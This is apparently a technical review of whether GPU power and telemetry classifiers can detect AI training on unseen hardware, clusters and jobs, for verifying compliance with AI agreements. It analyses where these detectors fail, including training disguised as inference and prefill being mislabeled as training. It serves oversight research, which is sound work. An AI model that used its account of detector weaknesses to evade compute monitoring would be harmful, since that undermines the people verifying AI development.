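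This also limits what we can learn from the published power data. Production software typically uses fused kernels, but Enskat and Wiesner turned fused attention off to keep their GPUs comparable, and Wang and colleagues used unfused attention by default in their fine-tuning runs.

Compilation mostly affects the start of a job. Wang and colleagues measured two steady power levels during vLLM startup, with brief bursts as it compiled the model and recorded kernel sequences for later replay. A short window from this period resembles neither prefill nor decode. Replaying a recorded sequence lets the CPU launch many kernels with one command, which shortens the gaps between them and can raise utilization.

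Data-loading settings can cancel the drop in utilization caused by a faster GPU. In the earlier example with parallel loading, a GPU eight times as fast spent half of each step waiting for data. If doubling the number of loading processes halves the loading time, utilization returns to 100% and the step time drops from 200 to 100 milliseconds.

Changing the framework can combine several of these effects. In most cases, InferNet's classifiers lost more accuracy when the framework changed than when the GPU changed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a comparison of TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of one climate network. The two versions used the hardware differently even though they learned about equally well.

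### Training spread over several GPUs

In sharded training, each GPU stores only part of the model. A common way of training in 16-bit precision needs about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer's 32-bit records. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 112 gigabytes, before counting the memory for training examples. Each GPU holds 28 gigabytes if the model is split evenly over four GPUs, or 14 if it is split over eight. The same job can therefore produce different memory readings on identical chips. The GPUs must also exchange weights, not only gradients, during each step.

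The way software divides work across GPUs also changes the power trace. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on four H100s in two ways. When each GPU held a full copy of the model, power rose and fell on all four together. When each held a different group of layers, the power peaks moved from one GPU to the next, and average power per GPU was lower. Iterations took about the same time in both cases, so a classifier that takes one GPU's trace as input would get a signal with a similar period but a different shape within each period.

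### The 286 configurations that are not training

As mentioned earlier, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether arithmetic intensity alone could identify training. Their 286 configurations of other work on an H100 NVL, chosen as difficult cases, came from six families:

| Family | Configurations | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model prefill (GPT-2, three sizes) | 115 | In FP32, nearly the same intensity as training |
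| Image-network inference (four ResNets) | 95 | Larger batches move it into the training range |
| Language-model decode (GPT-2, two sizes) | 30 | Reading the cache keeps it memory-bound |
| Vision transformer inference (three sizes) | 19 | In the training range even at batch 1 |
| Quantized ResNet-50 and GPT-2 | 18 | Precision changes the intensity but not the task |
| ResNet-50 forward pass only | 9 | Training without the backward pass or the update |

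A fixed rule that labels everything in the training range as training does not work, because it would mislabel the 101 configurations (35.3%) that fell within that range. The 35.3% does not estimate the rule's false-alarm rate in a real cluster, because almost three-quarters of the configurations come from two families and the configurations were not chosen to match real use. The training range also came from FP32 jobs, and the formula above implies that 16-bit training would have a different range.

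Even the simpler distinction between memory-bound and compute-bound work requires knowing the hardware. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) makes this distinction for each telemetry sample from a production system. The system's GPUs came in 40- and 80-gigabyte versions with different memory bandwidths, so the researchers had to infer the version from each server's identifier.

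The remaining clue is how the readings change over time. A training step has a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update, while a forward-only job repeats only the forward pass. The optimizer update may be the most useful of these for identifying training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe on the power cable of an H200 NVL and found that the update made training stand out most. They expect memory bandwidth to limit the update, which makes it draw less power than the two passes before it.

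But batch size affects this clue too, because the update's duration depends on the number of parameters, not the number of examples. If the update takes 50 milliseconds and the two passes take 200 milliseconds at batch size 8, the update takes up 20% of the step. At batch size 64, if the passes take eight times as long, it takes up 3%. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took 10 million readings a second and could record such a brief dip. Polling NVML once a second would usually miss the dip or average it with the rest of the step.

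Rahman and Tajdari don't report how accurately their own classifier, which uses features over time, labels the 286 configurations. The sweep shows that intensity alone is not enough, but not that features over time solve these cases.

### No published accuracy by batch size or precision

No published study appears to vary batch size or precision and report a workload classifier's accuracy at each setting. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models during inference and three kinds of training. Their classifier used amplitude-free features and reached 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. But they reduced the batch size only where memory required it, and they did not report accuracy by batch size.

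A later test suggests compute-bound inference deserves particular attention. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, built from different examples, to new recordings of ordinary prefill, also on an H200 NVL. One version labeled 2.4% of the windows as training and the other labeled 100%. The new recordings also differed from the originals in model, sampling rate and other details, so the result can't be attributed to batch size or precision.

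Wang and colleagues collected 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs that vary batch size, number of requests and precision under controlled conditions, so their data could support a direct test. However, the fine-tuning runs use nvidia-smi's instant power field, while the serving runs use a smoothed average from DCGM. A classifier trained on both could separate training from inference by the smoothing alone, and would then fail on a cluster that records every job with the same sensor. Anyone using the data would first have to smooth the fine-tuning readings to match.

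## Can a training detector work on a GPU model it has never seen?

Rahman and Tajdari appear to have published the only test of a training detector on GPU models missing from its training data. They left each of nine GPU models out of the training data in turn, and the detector was 100% accurate on eight of them. But it had probably seen the same jobs running on the other GPUs, so the result is good evidence that a detector can handle new hardware and much weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar jobs on new hardware.

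### Nine GPU models and 1,404 runs

The nine models span four generations. Six are data-center GPUs: two versions of the A100 (with 40 and 80 gigabytes of memory), the H100, the H100 NVL, the H200 and the B200. The other three are consumer GPUs: an RTX 4050 in a laptop, an RTX 5080 in a desktop and an RTX 5090 in the cloud. Proposed rules on AI development generally don't cover consumer GPUs, but Rahman and Tajdari included them to see how far the detector generalizes.

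The 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours, or five GPU-minutes per run on average. Startup therefore makes up a larger share of the telemetry than it would in a training run that lasts days.

Of the 867 training runs, 446 are ordinary: 180 of standard supervised training, 152 of sharded training on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, 72 in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model, and 42 of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The other 421 are training jobs disguised as something else, and one of the accuracy figures includes them. Most of the 352 inference runs use language models, from TinyLlama to DeepSeek-V3. The remaining 185 runs include 34 of an idle GPU.

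That makes 983 ordinary runs covering about 90 distinct workloads: 34 training, 40 inference, and either 16 or 19 others (the paper gives both numbers).

### Accuracy with all GPUs pooled

For the pooled test, Rahman and Tajdari combined the data from all nine GPU models and divided the runs into five parts. They tested the random forest on each part after training it on the other four. With 30-second windows, the average accuracy was the 98.2% mentioned earlier. The detector missed 1.1% of the windows of training activity and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others.

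Both the training and the test data included every GPU model, so this accuracy is not evidence of transfer. It also includes disguised jobs, although the paper presents it as a baseline without them. It covers 1,396 runs, but there are only 983 ordinary runs, so at least 413 must be disguised training. On ordinary runs alone, the reported accuracy is 100% for every GPU model, as long as the training data include other runs from that model.

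Window length made little difference. Accuracy was still 98.15% with 5-second windows, which contain only five readings from each sensor. Autocorrelations at lags of 5, 10 and 20 seconds can't be computed from so few readings, so most of the detector's accuracy must come from something other than slow periodic patterns. Average power draw and memory use are obvious candidates, and they are also among the features most likely to differ between GPU models.

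### Training on a single GPU model

In a harder test, Rahman and Tajdari trained a forest on one GPU model and tested it on another. Nine models give 72 such pairs, and in the 30 between data-center GPUs, accuracy was consistently above 90%. Forests trained on a consumer GPU often had accuracy below 50% on data-center GPUs. Transfer between consumer GPUs, and from data-center GPUs to consumer ones, was also weaker than between data-center GPUs.

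For comparison, a detector that always output "not training" would be right on 55% of all ordinary runs, though the mix of jobs differs between GPUs.

Memory alone could cause some of these failures. The RTX 4050 has 6 gigabytes, so every memory cutoff a forest learns from it is below 6 gigabytes. The 16-bit weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes, whether the model is training or answering questions. On an H200, both jobs would therefore be above every cutoff, and the forest could not use memory to tell them apart.

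The workloads also change in these pairs, because memory limits kept some of them from running on some GPUs. A forest trained on data from the laptop, for example, had no examples of training a 70-billion-parameter model. The accuracies below 50% therefore reflect both a new chip and new jobs, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

Rahman and Tajdari consider transfer from a single GPU model irrelevant to governance, since a regulator could collect data from several. But failures in such transfer could recur on future chips, because each new generation tends to have more power and memory than any GPU in the existing data, just as the H200 has more than the laptop GPU used to train a detector.

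### Leaving out one GPU model at a time

The table compares the leave-one-GPU-out results with a five-part test within each GPU model. Memory sizes are as the paper lists them.

| GPU model tested | Generation | Memory | Trained on the same model | Trained on the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4050 Laptop | Ada Lovelace | 6 GB | 95.14% | 100% |
| RTX 5080 | Blackwell | 16 GB | 99.93% | 100% |
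| RTX 5090 | Blackwell | 32 GB | 97.57% | 100% |
| A100 40GB | Ampere | 40 GB | 100% | 100% |
| A100 80GB | Ampere | 80 GB | 100% | 100% |
| H100 | Hopper | 80 GB | 99.43% | 100% |
| H100 NVL | Hopper | 94 GB | 99.52% | 100% |
| H200 | Hopper | 141 GB | 99.73% | 100% |
| B200 | Blackwell | 192 GB | 99.55% | 99.80% |

The paper's text gives 99.4% for the B200 instead of 99.80%, a small difference. If the B200 supplied a ninth of all the windows, or about 2,900, then 99.4% means roughly 18 misclassified windows and 99.80% means roughly 6. The average run has 19 windows, so all 18 errors could come from one misclassified run.

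Rahman and Tajdari don't specify which runs these results cover, but they probably cover only undisguised jobs, since the surrounding discussion is about those. Also, if the results included disguised jobs, the detector would have done better on GPU models it had never seen than in the pooled test, where it had seen every model and achieved 98.2%.

A score of 100% doesn't rule out a modest error rate, because the 983 ordinary runs average only 109 per GPU model. If a detector makes no mistakes on 109 independent runs, its true error rate could still be as high as 2.7% (at 95% confidence). The uncertainty here is larger because many runs repeat the same workloads and so are not independent.

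### Related GPUs in the training data

Most of the nine GPUs have a close relative among the other eight. The training data still includes the 80-gigabyte A100 when the 40-gigabyte version is left out, and both H100s when the H200 is left out. Only the RTX 4050 has no relative from its own generation, and the B200's Blackwell relatives are all consumer GPUs.

A stricter test would leave out a whole GPU generation. Leaving out both A100 models would also test whether the detector works with a different power sensor, since A100 readings are averaged over a much shorter time than the default readings on the other seven models. Currently, a forest tested on one A100 model has been trained on power readings from the other.

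Most of the GPUs also fall within the range that the others cover. The H200's 141 gigabytes of memory, for example, lie between the H100 NVL's 94 and the B200's 192. A future chip would probably exceed that range. Among the data-center GPUs, the B200 comes closest to this, and it is the only one of the nine on which the detector made errors, though very few. Testing in order of release would be closer to real use. The detector would train on the A100s and be tested on the Hopper GPUs, then train on the Hopper data as well and be tested on the B200.

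### A new GPU, but probably not a new job

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a regulator with telemetry from various GPUs could train one classifier and "deploy it site-agnostically", even on GPU models missing from the training data. Their test doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because it keeps the tested GPU model out of the training data but may not keep out the tested jobs.

All the workloads come from one project repository, and the paper doesn't mention removing the held-out GPU's workloads from the data for the other eight. The 983 ordinary runs covered about 90 workloads, so each workload ran about 11 times on average, probably on several GPU models.

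A detector could therefore succeed by recognizing specific jobs rather than training in general. Suppose one training script always uses 9.3 gigabytes and one inference script always uses 14.1. A forest that learns these two numbers on eight GPUs will label both scripts correctly on the ninth, but it would have no sound basis for labeling a new script that uses 11 gigabytes. Running identical scripts on every GPU makes this shortcut easier, because a script's memory use in gigabytes stays about the same across GPUs if its batch size doesn't change.

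Biologists have found the same problem in software that predicts whether a drug acts on a protein. *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri, 2026) describes simple baselines that used only one side of the pair, such as the protein. They performed about as well as advanced models, because many proteins had nearly the same answer for every drug. When the researchers balanced the test data so that each drug and protein had similar numbers of positive and negative answers, the baselines performed close to random guessing. GPU workloads are an extreme case of this imbalance, because a training script is training on every GPU.

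The paper's results suggest that familiar jobs helped. In the table above, the detector did at least as well on every GPU model when trained on the other eight models as when trained on four-fifths of that model's own runs. (With the text's figure for the B200, this is true of eight of the nine.) An unfamiliar chip shouldn't make the task easier, but part of the explanation may be that the other eight models supply more training data.

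The other part may be the jobs. Rahman and Tajdari describe the same-GPU test as using different workloads for training and testing, but they assigned runs to the five parts at random, so some workloads were probably in both the training and test data. Even so, 983 runs spread over 90 workloads and nine GPU models average only 1.2 runs per combination. Not every workload ran on every GPU, so the average is higher for the combinations that exist, but holding out one run must often have removed the only example of that workload on that GPU. In the leave-one-GPU-out test, the training data could still include examples of the same workload from other GPUs.

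In another test, they held out workloads properly, training a detector on every ordinary workload but one, with all GPU models pooled, and testing it on the one left out. The average accuracy was 97.6%, so the error rate for a new workload was 2.4%, compared with an average of about 0.02% for a new GPU model. The comparison is rough, because this detector may have used fewer features and the two averages weight the data differently. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a new workload is harder to classify than a familiar workload on a new GPU model.

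The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A detector that always mislabeled two of the 90 workloads and never mislabeled the rest would have an average accuracy of 97.8%, close to the reported figure, but it would be wrong every time for anyone running one of those two workloads.

### New jobs on a single GPU

Other studies have tested new jobs without changing the GPU. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) built a detector using only power recordings of Llama language models in training. The detector classed the training of Qwen, another family of language models, as similar to Llama training. Inference was less similar, as was the training of ResNet-50, an image network, while BERT training fell near the boundary. A detector built from only one kind of training may therefore miss another kind, even on the same GPU.

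Gargiulo and Kulp designed their test so that the detector could not tell training from inference just by recognizing the model. They recorded each language model during both training and inference, and kept all of a model's recordings on the same side of the train-test split. Their 97% accuracy is therefore better evidence that the detector recognizes training itself. But they used only one GPU, and they write that generalization to other devices and architectures "remains to be established".

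Kimpson shows how much the design of the jobs can matter. He built a new version of that classifier from 300 recordings that followed the original design but used the same GPU and probe as his own test jobs. On held-out groups of those recordings, it scored an F1 of 0.933, where 1 is perfect. It then flagged every window of ordinary prefill from one of his own jobs as training. The GPU and probe were the same, but his jobs were recorded in a different session.

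### Does dropping level features help?

The published transfer results don't answer this question, because they come from a single forest that separates training from everything else. Rahman and Tajdari don't report a leave-one-GPU-out test of the two-forest version, whose second forest drops many level features.

Such a test would have little room to show an improvement, since the single forest already scores almost 100%. The pairs with a consumer GPU as the source would be more informative. If dropping level features raised those accuracies from below 50% to around 90%, the benefit would be clear. Each forest's results would have to be reported separately, because only the second one drops features.

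### Hardware and jobs missing from the test

Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020, which excludes the V100. The nine NVML readings they used are available on every NVIDIA generation since Pascal, which came just before the V100's generation, so a test on the V100 could use the same readings.

The public MIT recordings could provide a partial test without new experiments. They contain five of the nine readings, all but the clock speeds and PCIe traffic. Someone could retrain the forest on those five, average the MIT data to one reading a second, and measure how often the detector recognizes V100 training. The labeled MIT jobs are all training jobs, so this test would reveal missed training but not false alarms.

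The test also leaves out AMD and Huawei GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's AI chips. Every job ran on a single server with at most eight GPUs, whereas large training runs use many servers and send data between them over a different kind of network. The largest model in training had 70 billion parameters. The paper also lists three other gaps: inference servers with many simultaneous users, data-processing pipelines and predictive analytics.

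Independently written jobs may be the most important omission. A regulator would monitor code from many organizations, with batch sizes, libraries and data loaders that differ from those in one research repository. Leaving one of that repository's workloads out of training is only a partial substitute, because the remaining workloads may share much of its code.

### A test that holds out both

Drug research offers a model for a better test. Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues (2014), in *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions*, distinguish four situations: the drug and the protein are both familiar, only the drug is new, only the protein is new, or both are new. Applied to GPU models and workloads, the same scheme gives a two-by-two grid. The accuracies are those reported for ordinary jobs:

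| | Workload in the training data | Workload missing from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **GPU model in the training data** | 100% | 97.6% |
| **GPU model missing from the training data** | 100% on eight of nine models (assuming familiar workloads) | No published result |

A regulator most needs the result for the empty cell, which can't be inferred from the other three. For example, a detector might first check whether a job's memory use matches that of a job it knows. If it does, the detector assigns the known job's label. If not, it labels the job "training" when power exceeds 188 watts, the cutoff from the earlier invented example.

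- A familiar job on a new GPU gets the right label, because its memory use matches.
- A new job on the old GPU gets the right label, because the power cutoff works there.
- A new job on an H100 always gets the label "training", because even inference draws at least 210 watts. If half the new jobs are inference, accuracy is 50%.

Testing a new GPU and a new workload separately would give 100% both times and miss the problem entirely.

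Such failures occur in practice on a related task. Lee, Phanishayee and Mahajan (2024), in *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference*, predicted how long GPT-3 would take to run on an H100 when neither had appeared in the training data. Two earlier methods were off by 121.4% and 30.8% on average, while their own method, NeuSight, was off by 2.3%. NeuSight learns how fully a job uses a chip, then calculates the time using the chip's known limits on speed and memory bandwidth.

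One of the earlier methods also took the chip's memory size, bandwidth, number of processing units and peak speed as inputs. Its error on matrix multiplication still reached 127% on an A100, which was not in its training data. Adding chip specifications to a training detector's features might therefore not be enough for it to work on new GPU models, especially if it is trained on only nine.

To fill the empty cell, a researcher would remove one GPU generation and about a fifth of the workloads from the training data. All versions of a network should stay together, so that if GPT-2 inference is held out, GPT-2 training is too. The researcher would also hold back some runs of the remaining workloads on the remaining GPUs. One forest, trained on everything else, could then label data from all four cells. Because the same forest produces all four accuracies, differences between them could not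 come from the amount of training data.

This design uses much of the data for testing. If the researcher held out one of nine GPU models and a fifth of the workloads, and every combination had the same amount of data, 71% would remain for training. The cell where both the GPU model and the workload are new would contain 2%, and the two cells where only one is new would contain 27%. Pahikkala and colleagues set aside data where only one is new, but this design tests on it. Repeating the procedure for every GPU model and every fifth of the workloads would require training 45 forests, and would test each workload as a new one on every GPU model it ran on.

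This test needs only the existing telemetry. If accuracy with both held out stayed near 97%, the change of hardware would add little difficulty. If it fell far below that, the 100% scores would have depended on familiar jobs. Running the test with and without level features would also show whether dropping them helps.

Research on drug interactions gives some reason to expect a detector to perform worse on a GPU model that wasn't in its training data. In *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models*, Kpanou, Osseni and colleagues (2021) found that models could identify new interactions between drugs in their training data but generalized poorly to other drugs.

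### Replications and later versions

No one appears to have replicated the transfer results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rahman works, lists no later version of Rahman and Tajdari's paper on its page dated June 17, 2026.

Rahman has planned a follow-up with six RTX 3090s, according to *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a project page on the funding website Manifund. The follow-up would rerun the existing experiments, run new ones, and add physical measurements, including temperature, sound and magnetic fields. The page gives no results yet. The RTX 3090 would be the tenth GPU model and the first consumer GPU from the Ampere generation. Rerunning the existing experiments would again test familiar jobs on a new GPU. The new experiments could supply the missing case, unfamiliar jobs on a new GPU, if the detector's training data included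 neither those jobs nor any RTX 3090 recordings.

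## What happens when the GPU model stays the same but the cluster, day or jobs change?

The leave-one-GPU-out test changed the chip but probably kept the same jobs. When a classifier moves to a second cluster with the same GPU model, the chip's specifications stay the same but the cooling, network, software and users change. No published study appears to have trained a workload classifier on one cluster and tested it on another with the same GPU model. The closest evidence comes from surveys of how much GPUs of the same model differ, and from two studies that put a current probe on an H200 NVL.

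### Identical GPUs with different readings

GPUs of the same model don't perform identically. *PAL* (Jain, Tran and colleagues, 2024) attributes the differences to manufacturing, the sorting of chips into grades, power management and uneven cooling. A GPU that is slow one week also tends to be slow the next.

In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) ran the same large matrix multiplication on most of the GPUs in each of five clusters, which ranged in size from 216 to 27,648 GPUs. Excluding outliers, the spread in running time was between 5% and 9% of the median in every cluster.

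Most of this spread comes from the power limit. A chip that reaches its limit lowers its clock speed until its power draw is within the limit, and less efficient chips have to slow down more. On Vortex, a water-cooled cluster, two V100s ran the multiplication at the same temperature and almost the same power. One settled at 1,327 megahertz and the other at 1,440, and their running times differed by 8%.

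Jobs that stay below the limit behave differently. Their clocks mostly stay at the maximum, but their power draw can vary widely from one GPU to another. Running time barely varies when memory speed is the main limit, but it can still vary a lot in training. Sinha and colleagues ran several jobs on Longhorn, an air-cooled cluster of V100s in Texas:

| Job | Spread in running time | Spread in power |
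|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, one GPU | 9% | Most GPUs close to the 300 W limit |
| ResNet-50 training, four GPUs | 22% | 104% |
| ResNet-50 training, one GPU | 14% | 24% |
| BERT training, four GPUs | 8% | 87% |
| Molecular simulation, one GPU | Under 1% | 20% |
| PageRank (ranking the nodes of a network), one GPU | 1% | 22% |

Some of the slowest ResNet-50 runs drew as little as 76 watts, a quarter of the limit. The 188-watt cutoff from the earlier invented example would label them "inference", although the job, the GPU model and the cluster were the same.

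The very large spreads for ResNet-50 and BERT may be partly due to the researchers summarizing each run by its median power. Suppose a job draws 280 watts when busy and 80 watts otherwise. If it is busy 55% of the time, its median is 280 watts, and if it is busy 45% of the time, its median is 80 watts. The mean falls only from 190 to 170 watts. A classifier that uses medians or other percentiles has the same weakness.

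*PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found similar variation in Meta's production clusters. It timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 GPUs, from the V100 to the H200. Running times varied by 1.6% to 14% between GPUs of the same model, depending on the test. Among A100s, clock speeds differed by about 500 megahertz and power by 140 watts, or about a third of a 400-watt limit.

Repeating a job on one GPU usually gives more consistent results. Sinha and colleagues found that repeated runs typically varied by 0.12% on the V100s of Summit, the largest cluster they tested, and by 0.44% on Longhorn, but by 6% on a cluster of AMD GPUs. Golden and colleagues found variation of 1% to 6.5% when they ran the same multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU.

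*ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) ran identical programs about every two weeks for more than a year on three clusters in Erlangen, Germany. Speed stayed within 1% on any one chip and differed by up to 5% between chips of the same type. Each chip had its own characteristic combination of power, clock speed and temperature.

A classifier trained on only a few chips could therefore learn to recognize the chips instead of the jobs, as it could with the sensor errors described earlier. Pooling data from several chips can also mislead it. Ujeniya and colleagues found that a higher clock speed went with better performance on each of two Intel servers in Erlangen, but with worse performance when they combined the data, because the server with the higher clock speed was slower overall.

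Speed differences of 5% to 10% are small compared with those between GPU generations. They matter most for a classifier whose classes are similar, such as one that distinguishes nine U-Nets.

### Cooling and power caps

Cooling affects temperature readings much more than it affects speed. During the matrix multiplication, the median V100 ran at 66°C on air-cooled Longhorn and 46°C on water-cooled Vortex. Two of the seven sensors in the MIT challenge measure temperature, and a temperature cutoff that a classifier learns on one of these clusters could be useless on the other.

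The relationship between temperature and speed can change too. On Longhorn, hotter V100s tended to be slower, with a correlation of 0.46 between temperature and running time, but on Vortex the correlation was only 0.04. Ujeniya and colleagues likewise found that hotter GPUs were slower on an air-cooled A100 cluster but not on a water-cooled H100 cluster. A classifier that learned to correct for heat on the air-cooled machines would make a correction that doesn't apply to the others.

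Some operators also cap power below the chip's normal limit to save energy or fit more GPUs into a building. On 12 V100s, Sinha and colleagues found that lowering the limit from 300 to 150 watts increased the spread in running time from 9% to 18%. A cap therefore increases the differences between GPUs of the same model, and dividing measured power by the cap corrects only for the lower power.

### Network and storage

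A job that runs on several servers exchanges gradients over the cluster's network. Each server in MIT's cluster, the source of the V100 benchmark, has a 25-gigabit-per-second Ethernet connection, which the operators configured for multi-GPU training, and a 100-gigabit connection of another kind. Each H100 server in Erlangen has four 200-gigabit connections.

Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters trains on two servers, each with one H100. Each server must send 2 gigabytes of gradients per step. Computation takes 0.5 seconds at 650 watts, and the GPU draws 100 watts while it waits for the exchange to finish:

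| | 25 gigabits per second | 800 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Time to exchange gradients | 0.64 s | 0.02 s |
| Step time | 1.14 s | 0.52 s |
| Share of time at low power | 56% | 4% |
| Average power | 341 W | 629 W |
| Average power as a share of the limit | 0.49 | 0.90 |

With the earlier cutoff of 0.625, a classifier would label this job "inference" on the slow network and "training" on the fast one. Real software sends gradients while the backward pass is still running, which hides some of the wait, so the difference would usually be smaller. Slow storage has a similar effect when the GPU has to wait for training examples.

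Network delays also make a job's timing less regular. Golden and colleagues timed all-reduce exchanges on H200s. For large messages, the times were nearly constant within a server, but between servers the slowest exchanges took up to ten times as long as the average. In a production training run on more than 64,000 GPUs, the median step took 19.3 seconds, and one step in 20 took longer than 21.6 seconds. A 30-second window wouldn't contain two complete steps of this run, so no periodicity feature could detect the repetition.

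### Shared and idle GPUs

Clusters also differ in whether jobs can share a GPU. Li, Arora and colleagues report in *AI-Enabling Workloads on Large-Scale GPU-Accelerated System* that MIT's cluster never puts two jobs on the same GPU. Where operators allow sharing, NVML's power and utilization readings combine all the jobs on the card. A classifier trained on MIT's data would have no examples of a chatbot and a small training job running together.

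In 40% of the multi-GPU jobs on MIT's cluster, at least one GPU was idle. Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer with A100s, assigns all four GPUs in a server even to a user who asks for one, which can leave the other three idle. Giving every GPU its job's label would therefore teach a classifier to label some idle GPUs as training.

### Different users and different records

Even with the same hardware, two clusters can run very different work. Li and colleagues analyzed 47,120 GPU jobs run on MIT's cluster over 125 days. The median job averaged 16% GPU utilization and used 9% of the GPU's memory. Many were short experiments or interactive programming sessions, and even jobs from the same user varied widely. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* analyzed 75,703 jobs run on Perlmutter in March 2025. Median utilization was 38% for jobs on a single server,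 and memory speed mainly limited 81% of all jobs.

The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Perlmutter study left out jobs shorter than three minutes or with average utilization below 1%. But they show that a high score on MIT's labeled recordings doesn't guarantee a high score even on MIT's own cluster. The labeled jobs were complete training runs launched by staff, while much of what users run is unfinished, mostly idle, or neither training nor inference.

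The clusters also record telemetry at different rates. MIT's cluster takes GPU readings every tenth of a second and Perlmutter every ten seconds, so a 30-second window holds 300 readings per sensor at MIT and 3 on Perlmutter.

Software changes even at a single site. MIT's operators release new system-wide versions of PyTorch, TensorFlow and other libraries twice a year. If a classifier is built in January, jobs could be running a different set of kernels by the end of the year, with the same hardware and user code.

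### A current probe on an H200 NVL

The two studies with a current probe come closer to testing a change of jobs on the same GPU model. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil around the power cable of one H200 NVL. The coil senses the magnetic field of the current in the cable, but it responds only to changes faster than 34 cycles a second, so it can't measure average power. Their classifier's 30 amplitude-free features describe how the ripple in the current is divided among high and low frequencies, and how its strength rises and falls during a job.

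The 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long, consist of 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work. The 17 language models had between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters. The classifier first separates AI work from everything else, then training from inference. It was 97% accurate on unseen models, while always answering "training" would be 55% accurate.

The accuracy also didn't depend on very fast sampling. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the rate from 9.8 million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%.

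Kimpson then recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 NVL. Both studies used a GPU hosted by the same company, Amodo Design, so the hardware changed very little, but the jobs changed much more. Kimpson used one language model with 168 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the smallest model in the earlier study, and recorded prefill and decode separately.

He rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings. One learned only from the ordinary recordings, and the other from a larger set. The table sets the prefill results mentioned earlier beside those for his other recordings, as the share of windows each classifier labeled as training:

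| Kimpson's recordings | Classifier built from ordinary recordings | Classifier built from the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Decode | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Decode and prefill combined | 0.4% | 16.7% |

Kimpson had set a 20% limit on false alarms for decode and prefill combined, and both classifiers met it. The second met it only because his data contained five decode windows for every prefill window. On a server that spent equal time on decode and prefill, the second classifier would raise false alarms on half of the inference windows.

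All the prefill windows came from a single 14-minute run, so the 2.4% and the 100% each describe one job. They show that a classifier can fail completely on an ordinary job, but not how often this happens.

### Why prefill resembles training

Prefill runs the same forward pass as training, and both keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. Decode mostly waits for memory, so prefill's telemetry can look more like training's than like decode's.

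The backward pass also consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, so training differs from inference mainly in its quieter optimizer update. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of training and inference differ most clearly below 200 Hz.

All of Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings are forward passes over 512-token sequences, with the same batch size as training and no decoding. The inference examples used to train both rebuilt classifiers therefore resembled prefill and included no decode, yet both classifiers labeled decode perfectly and one failed on prefill. A classifier that had learned inference only from decode would probably mistake prefill for training, but that doesn't explain Kimpson's result.

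The larger set of examples is the more likely cause. It added examples of training disguised as inference, which may have taught the classifier to treat ordinary forward passes as training. Kimpson's small model may also have contributed, because its passes were much shorter than any in the original recordings.

### Differences in sampling and features

Kimpson's measurements also differed from the originals in ways that may partly explain his results. He took 200,000 readings a second, so he resampled the earlier recordings to that rate and used 25 features instead of 30. On Gargiulo and Kulp's data, his version of the ordinary classifier reached 91% accuracy instead of 97%. The lower sampling rate probably explains only part of that loss, since their version still reached 94.9% at 153,000 readings a second.

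The recordings also differed in filtering. As with slow polling of NVML, ripple too fast for the sampling rate shows up as false, slower ripple unless a filter removes it first. Kimpson's recordings had no filter for this, but the resampled ones did, so features above about 10,000 cycles a second aren't quite comparable between the two datasets.

This probably had little effect on prefill. Kimpson estimated that the false ripple added at most 0.32% to the signal's variance during training, which keeps the chip busy as prefill does. When the GPU was idle and the current was small, the false ripple could be up to 13 times as strong as the real signal.

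The measurement differences cannot fully explain the gap between 2.4% and 100%, because both classifiers used the same features and labeled the same windows. They could have moved prefill closer to the boundary between the classes, but the choice of examples determined which side it fell on.

Kimpson also trained a classifier on his own recordings, including prefill, and it flagged 4% of the prefill windows. Those windows were in its training data, so the 4% does not estimate how often it would flag new prefill. The threshold for flagging was also unusually low. Kimpson set it from other recordings of decode and idle, nearly all of which scored exactly zero, so the threshold was zero too. If the first stage had classed a window as AI work, one vote for "training" among 500 trees was enough to flag it.

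A verifier could not have predicted from the two rebuilt classifiers themselves which one would fail. Kimpson found out by testing them on labeled prefill from the GPU he was monitoring.

### Recording the permitted jobs

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes a way to avoid this dependence on examples from elsewhere. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code running in a data center and record the chips' activity while they could confirm which permitted jobs were running. They would then give up access to the code but keep monitoring the chips for activity that differed from the recordings.

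Kimpson appears to have run the first test of this idea with an external sensor. He used an isolation forest, a method that learns from only one class of examples. Each tree splits the data at random points on randomly chosen features. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate from the rest, so a window scores higher the fewer splits it needs on average.

Kimpson fitted the forest to 680 windows of permitted work: 340 of decode, 170 of prefill and 170 of idle. Kimpson set the threshold using separate recordings of decode and idle, at the score that 5% of those windows exceeded. The method used no examples of training workloads.

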